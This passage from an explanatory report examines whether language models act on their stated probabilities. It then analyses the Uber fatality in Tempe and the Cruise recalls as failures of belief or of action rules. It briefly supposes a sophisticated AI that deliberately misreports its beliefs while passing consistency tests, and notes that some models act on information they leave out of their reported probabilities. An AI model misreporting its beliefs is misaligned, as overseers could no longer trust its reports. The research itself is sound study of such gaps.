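- Higher stated probabilities should shift decisions consistently towards those that suit a patient who has the condition.

To see why the first condition matters, suppose a model reports a 0.3 probability of illness for patients in two groups but diagnoses the illness in only one group. If patients in that group are ill more often, the model has used information that it left out of its reported probabilities.

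All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first condition. Knowing Llama 4 Scout's decision as well as its stated probability reduced the error in predicting the patient's condition by about 15% on average. For the other models the reduction was 5 to 6%, though for DeepSeek R1 and the minimal version of GPT-5 that average could be due to chance. Only one combination, Llama 4 Scout on a task about fever in children, clearly violated the second condition.

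Yamin and colleagues also tested whether the stated probabilities were coherent. In an invented example, a model says that half of a group of patients smoke, and that the probability of a disease is 0.5 for smokers and 0.1 for non-smokers. It should then give a probability of 0.3 for a patient in the group whose smoking status it does not know. The models often failed such consistency checks, and those that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well on these. So a model can act on its stated probabilities even when they are incoherent.

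If a model meets the two conditions, an observer cannot distinguish it from a nearly rational agent that holds the reported belief. This does not prove that the model holds that belief, because a sophisticated agent that deliberately misreported its beliefs could also meet the conditions.

Newer models seem to connect belief and action more closely. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, studied nine models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, which are more recent than the GPT-5 that Yamin and colleagues used. The tasks were screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden enemy in the party game Werewolf and predicting the results of social science experiments. Each task had 500 cases, and each model answered 16 prompts per case, some about probabilities and some about decisions. Smolin and Wilder tried to summarise the model's belief about each case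 in a single number and predict its remaining answers from that number.

For the most capable models, the predictions usually ranked two cases with different answers in the right order between 80% and 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the best models, the answer to one direct question about the probability had over 90% of the predictive power of the belief inferred from all the other answers.

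Smolin and Wilder also described the same decision in three ways, all of which implied that the model should act if the probability was above a third. They stated this threshold directly, said that missing a case was twice as bad as a false alarm, or described acting as a bet that would win two points or lose one. Weaker models often required a higher probability before acting when the prompt described a bet, but the strongest models largely treated the three descriptions alike.

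The tests differ, so these results do not simply overturn the earlier ones. A model that always required an extra 10 percentage points before betting would sometimes bet on the wrong side by Pal and colleagues' measure, yet Smolin and Wilder could predict its choices well. Neither Yamin and colleagues nor Smolin and Wilder repeated the Metaculus bets with newer models. A model with bad beliefs can also make predictable choices, since it may act consistently on a single probability that its evidence does not support.

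Even an accurate report of a model's belief may be out of date when the model acts. Smolin and Wilder had two of the weaker models reason about each case several times and asked for probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in a model's answers about the same case depended on which piece of reasoning it had written. A model that reasons again before it decides can therefore reach a different belief from the one it reported in another conversation.

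Other studies measure only beliefs. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports that larger and more capable models update more consistently with Bayes' theorem. *Martingale Score* (2025) measures how well a model's starting belief predicts the direction in which its reasoning will move that belief, using the same property as Augenblick and Rabin's test. In *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026), the researchers put 14 related questions about a share price to GPT-OSS-120B on each of 100 occasions, and calculated the profit a bookmaker could guarantee by betting against its answers. This profit averaged about 0.2% of the stakes and reached 1% on six occasions. Rounding could account for at most 0.005%, so the incoherence was real but small.

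Training can make models contradict themselves much more often. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) compares leading models with versions that researchers had trained on narrow material to give them an unusual trait for study. The leading models rarely contradicted themselves when asked the same question several times, but the specially trained ones often took incompatible positions. Someone who infers a steady belief from a single answer by such a model may therefore be wrong.

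### The collision in Tempe

In a car, engineers can read the belief directly from the system's records, which removes the problem of unreliable reports. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle belonging to the company Uber struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) includes a record of how the system classified her and where it expected her to go:

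| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |

None of these predicted paths crossed the path of the car. The system never classified her as a pedestrian.

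The changing labels did harm because another component stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path whenever the classification changed. The system treated any object labelled "other" as stationary, and predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane. Each new label therefore made the system discard the evidence that she was walking steadily across the road. This is the kind of failure that Rakow's argument from components allows for, since no part of the system ensured that the label and the predicted path made sense together.

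The system had several seconds of observations showing an object crossing its path, but its belief did not fit this evidence.

Up to this point, the choice matched the belief. If the object was standing in another lane or travelling along it, driving on was reasonable. A correct prediction 2.5 seconds before impact would probably have prevented the collision. The car was then nearly 50 metres away, travelling at 44.6 miles per hour, and needed roughly 42 metres to stop within the system's limits on how hard and how suddenly it could brake.

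The system recognised the danger too late. According to *Blind Spot*, a newsletter account of the accident, 1.5 seconds before impact the woman was partly in the vehicle's lane, but the system still classified her as stationary and planned to steer around her. It then detected a moving bicycle on a collision course and abandoned that plan. According to the trade publication Smart Cities Dive, the system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact.

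From then on, the rule for action also mattered. Uber's engineers had programmed the system to delay emergency braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over. They worried that the car would otherwise brake violently for hazards that did not exist. After that second, the system would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if this could still prevent the collision. If not, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually. The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

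The one-second delay was an automatic decision in Rakow's sense, because the engineers had set it in advance and it applied whatever the system believed about the hazard. It was also a response to unreliable beliefs, since a system that often detects hazards that aren't there has some reason to wait before acting on its beliefs.

The refusal to brake hard in an unavoidable collision is harder to classify. In Rakow's model, a system whose only relevant goal is to avoid a collision has no reason to prefer braking once a collision is certain, because every action fails that goal. Braking hard becomes the best action only if the engineers add a goal such as colliding at the lowest possible speed. So a system can choose well given its beliefs and listed goals and still do something terrible because the list is incomplete.

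The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road, rather than the software, as the probable cause of the collision. Her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. If she had been attentive, she would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. The NTSB listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors. Uber had also switched off the vehicle's original automatic emergency braking during these tests.

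Uber later improved the software's beliefs by having it keep an object's earlier positions when the object's label changed. Uber also changed the action rule so that the software could brake as hard as its limits allowed to reduce the severity of a crash. Fortune (2019) reports Uber's claim that the new software would have identified the woman and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

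### The Cruise car in San Francisco

In October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The car then dragged her, the trade publication Just Auto reports. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), submitted on 2 November, covers the collision detection software in 950 vehicles.

A document from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which oversees such recalls, quotes Cruise's description of the defect. After some collisions, the software could make the car try to pull over instead of "remaining stationary when a pullover is not the desired post-collision response". This could happen after the car hit a pedestrian who was low on the ground in front of it.

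Pulling over makes sense after many minor collisions, because a car that stops in a traffic lane is a danger to others. Whether doing so here was a failure of belief or of the action rule depends on what the car believed when it moved:

| What the car believed | Why it pulled over | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody was in front of it or underneath it | Pulling over seemed safest | Belief |
| Someone might be there | The rule ignored the possibility | Action rule |
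| Someone was there | The rule applied to every collision | Action rule |

Cruise's description is compatible with all three rows. The company located the defect in collision detection, the part of the software that determines what has happened, which makes the first row more likely. The car's possible beliefs may also not have distinguished between a collision that leaves someone under the car and one that does not. In that case, changing the action rule alone could not have made the car respond differently to the two.

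The second row matters because the stakes are very unequal. Suppose we score the harm of staying in the lane as 1 and the harm of dragging someone as 1,000. Staying is then better whenever the probability that someone is there exceeds 0.001. A car could justifiably assign a 99% probability to nobody being there and still choose badly by pulling over.

A later Cruise recall concerned the opposite kind of error, acting when no action was needed. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) covers 1,194 units with software from before 14 May 2024. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* on this recall, the cars could brake unexpectedly, and a vehicle close behind might then hit them. Uber's engineers had introduced their one-second delay to prevent this kind of unnecessary braking.

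The NHTSA report does not give the cause of the braking. A car could brake because it wrongly believes there is an obstacle ahead, which is a belief failure, or because a bad choice rule makes it brake hard with another vehicle right behind it, even though it correctly gives an obstacle a very low probability. Investigators could distinguish the two only with a record of what the system believed at the time, like the one from Tempe.
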